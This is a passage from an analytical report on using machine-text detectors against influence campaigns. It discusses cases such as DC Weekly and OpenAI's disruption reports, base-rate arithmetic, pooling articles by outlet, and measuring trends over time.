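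Until 20 September the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date, searching for a sentence from an article no longer turned up an original. Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to a source, because the facts, quotations, images and publication dates were the same. Some articles also contained instructions to the language model or notes from it. In one note, the article's tone was described as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". Another note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the generator and mentioned Fox News, the source of the original story.

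These notes are a real example of the tell-tale phrase in the theory of pooling, where a single occurrence can be enough to identify machine text. If a campaign's software leaves such a note in one article in 1,000, a site with 5,000 articles has a 99% chance of containing at least one, which an ordinary text search can find. The instructions also provide evidence of the operators' purpose, which a detector's score cannot.

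Language models seem to have helped the campaign. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch, and it covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The switch is well established, but Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out other changes in the operation at the same time.

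OpenAI held most of the evidence of a second campaign, including ChatGPT requests that no outsider could have seen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The investigation began with machine-written social media posts and led to the institute's website. The operators wrote their requests in Russian, hid their location with VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. They also requested logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summaries of the channels' activity.

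The institute's website was very different from its social media posts. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some with false authors. The site attributed one article on migration, written by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science. A search for copied text would have exposed this website far more easily than a detector of machine text.

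OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases in October. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation set up a research centre on relations between India and Latin America. It hired local people who apparently didn't know who was behind it, and their original research made up much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors.

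A provider's records can also contain a campaign's internal paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes operators who used ChatGPT to draft and edit their work reports, and those reports revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

OpenAI's cases can't show how often each kind of evidence exposes a campaign, because a company that searches its own records will miss operators who ran an open-weight model on their own computers. It also sees only part of an operation that uses several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used more than one company's models. OpenAI states that its models didn't produce the articles on the Burke Institute's website, but another company's model could have written the few that weren't copies. The cases do show that machine text can be a small or late addition to a campaign, and that providers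 hold evidence no detector can recover from the published text.

### Why a perfect detector would flag mostly ordinary articles

Suppose a defender wants to find one campaign's 1,000 articles, all machine-written, in a collection of 1,000,000. Suppose also that another 200,000 are machine-written for ordinary reasons, such as advertising, translation or routine news. A perfect detector of machine text would flag all 201,000 and nothing else, but only about 0.5% of the flagged articles would belong to the campaign. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flagged article, checking them all would take 16,750 hours.

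The flags are still useful. Only 0.1% of all the articles belong to the campaign, and the detector makes that share about five times larger among the flagged articles by removing 799,000 human ones. A better detector couldn't improve on this, because this one already classifies the articles correctly. A realistic detector that caught 95% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones would do almost as well. It would flag about 191,700 articles, of which 950, again 0.5%, would belong to the campaign.

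The result depends mainly on the share of non-campaign articles that are machine-written. The next table changes only that share, keeping the 1,000 campaign articles and the perfect detector.

| Other articles that are machine-written | Articles flagged | Flags that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11,000 | 9.1% |
| 9% | about 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 20% | about 201,000 | 0.5% |
| 50% | about 500,000 | 0.2% |

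The first row described the web reasonably well in 2019, when researchers proposed detection as a defence. The second row corresponds to American newspapers in 2025, and the third is close to the estimate for all web pages in 2026. Machine text is also common among the sources that AI search tools cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and Pangram flagged about 16% of the sources in the answers as machine-written.

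As machine text becomes more common, a detector's flags are more likely to be correct about authorship. In Schnell's classroom example, the share of correct flags would rise from 16% to 95% if half of all essays were machine-written. But the flags become less useful for finding a campaign, because more of the correct ones point to ordinary writers.

Machine authorship is also poor evidence that an article is false, as Schuster and colleagues argued in 2019. Macko and colleagues' rule flagged 3.27% of the fake election articles in their data and 2.61% of the real ones, which is consistent with this argument. If half of all articles were fake, a flagged article would have only about a 56% chance of being fake.

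The opposite failure occurs when people write a campaign's text. If they wrote half of the 1,000 articles in the example, a perfect detector would miss all 500, and only 0.25% of the articles it flagged would belong to the campaign. A flag can even be evidence that an article is not part of a campaign. At most two of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the Burke Institute's website were original, so at most 6% of the sample was machine text, unless the copied articles were also machine-written. If 24% of web pages contain machine text, a defender looking for sites with an unusually large amount of it would have considered this site less suspicious than average.

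### Pooling texts by outlet or account

A defender who groups articles by website can find outlets that publish almost entirely machine text, which a list of individually flagged articles doesn't show. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written articles and rarely flags human-written ones, and the defender checks 30 articles from each site. The detector would flag two or three at a newspaper where 9% of articles are machine-written, and about 27 at a site that publishes only machine text.

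Pooling would have suited DC Weekly after September 2023. The site's dozen or so invented stories were a tiny part of its output, and the operators may have written them by hand. But they also published thousands of rewritten news articles to make the site look genuine, and pooling can detect those as a group. Before September 2023, the same test would have found mostly human writing.

Pooling results across a site's pages works only if the detector's errors don't cluster by site. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives do cluster, perhaps because features of a site's template trigger the detector across its pages. If an average false-positive rate of 4.5% meant that every human page had an independent 4.5% chance of a false flag, fewer than one human site in 100 million would have half of 20 pages flagged. But the same average could also arise if the detector flagged every page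 on 4.5% of human sites and none on the others. Among a million human sites, 45,000 would then look entirely machine-written, and checking more pages from each wouldn't help.

The defender can reduce this risk by testing pages that the site published before 2022, if the site is that old. A second detector can also help if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 old pages that the open detector had wrongly flagged, so a platform could screen sites with a cheap detector and pay for a better one only on the sites that the cheap one flags.

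Pooling also requires grouping the texts correctly. The Iranian campaign placed its articles in outlets that published many other writers, so grouping by outlet would have weakened the evidence by mixing in those writers' work. Grouping by byline would have given about 14 articles for each invented journalist. But the operators had used ChatGPT to improve the articles, so a detector might label them as AI-assisted, as it might the work of many real journalists. On social media, single posts are often too short to judge, so the defender needs a reliable way to link accounts before combining their posts.

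Even if all these conditions hold, the result only estimates how much machine text an outlet publishes. Many outlets with a high share will be advertising businesses or small companies with no connection to a campaign.

### Ranking cases and measuring trends

A high share of machine text on a site can be one reason for investigators to check it sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 sites belongs to a campaign, that stolen author photographs are 100 times as common on campaign sites as on others, and that a high share of machine text is five times as common. A site with stolen photographs then has a 9% chance of belonging to a campaign. If it also has a high share of machine text, the chance rises to 33%, and investigators have more reason to check it first.

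That calculation assumes that the two signs are independent among ordinary sites, which is doubtful. Commercial sites that publish cheap articles for advertising revenue may use both invented authors and language models. If every ordinary site with stolen photographs also published mostly machine text, finding machine text on such a site would leave the chance at 9% at most. Signs more specific to coordination, such as the same invented quotation or image on apparently unrelated sites, would be more useful, although they can also mislead. OpenAI found that an X account in one Chinese operation had posted images also shared by accounts from an earlier operation, but judged that this wasn't enough to prove a connection.

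A ranking needs less accuracy than an automatic decision, because a person checks each case before anyone acts on it. The scores don't have to be correct probabilities as long as sites nearer the top are more likely to belong to a campaign. But investigators can't tell whether the ranking works unless they record what they find, including at some sites chosen at random. They also need another way to find campaigns that copy text or employ writers, because a ranking that gives much weight to machine text would put those campaigns' sites near the bottom.

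Measuring trends depends least on classifying individual texts correctly. If a detector's false-positive rate stays the same from one year to the next, it raises both years' estimates by a similar amount, so much of the error cancels out when the two are compared. A researcher could therefore measure whether known misinformation sites are adopting language models faster than other sites, or in which languages machine text is growing.

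This works only if the detector's error rates stay stable. Suppose 20% of pages are machine-written in each of two years and the false-positive rate stays at 5%. If newer models are easier to detect, so that the true-positive rate rises from 60% to 75%, the share of flagged pages rises from 16% to 19%. A researcher who assumed a constant true-positive rate of 67.5% would calculate that the share of machine-written pages rose from 17.6% to 22.4%, when it had not changed. Visokay and colleagues allow the error rates to change once, after 2021, but not gradually between 2023 and 2026. Some of the faster growth they found since 2025 could therefore come from a change in how easily the detector recognises newer text, although this is unlikely to explain the whole rise from almost nothing to a quarter of all pages.

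Samples from different periods also have to be comparable. Macko and colleagues found that the flagged share of posts on X about the US election rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in November. Campaigns may have used more machine text as the vote approached, but ordinary users may have done so too, or a change in topics or post lengths may have raised the false-positive rate. To connect such a rise to a campaign, researchers would have to examine the accounts that posted the flagged text.
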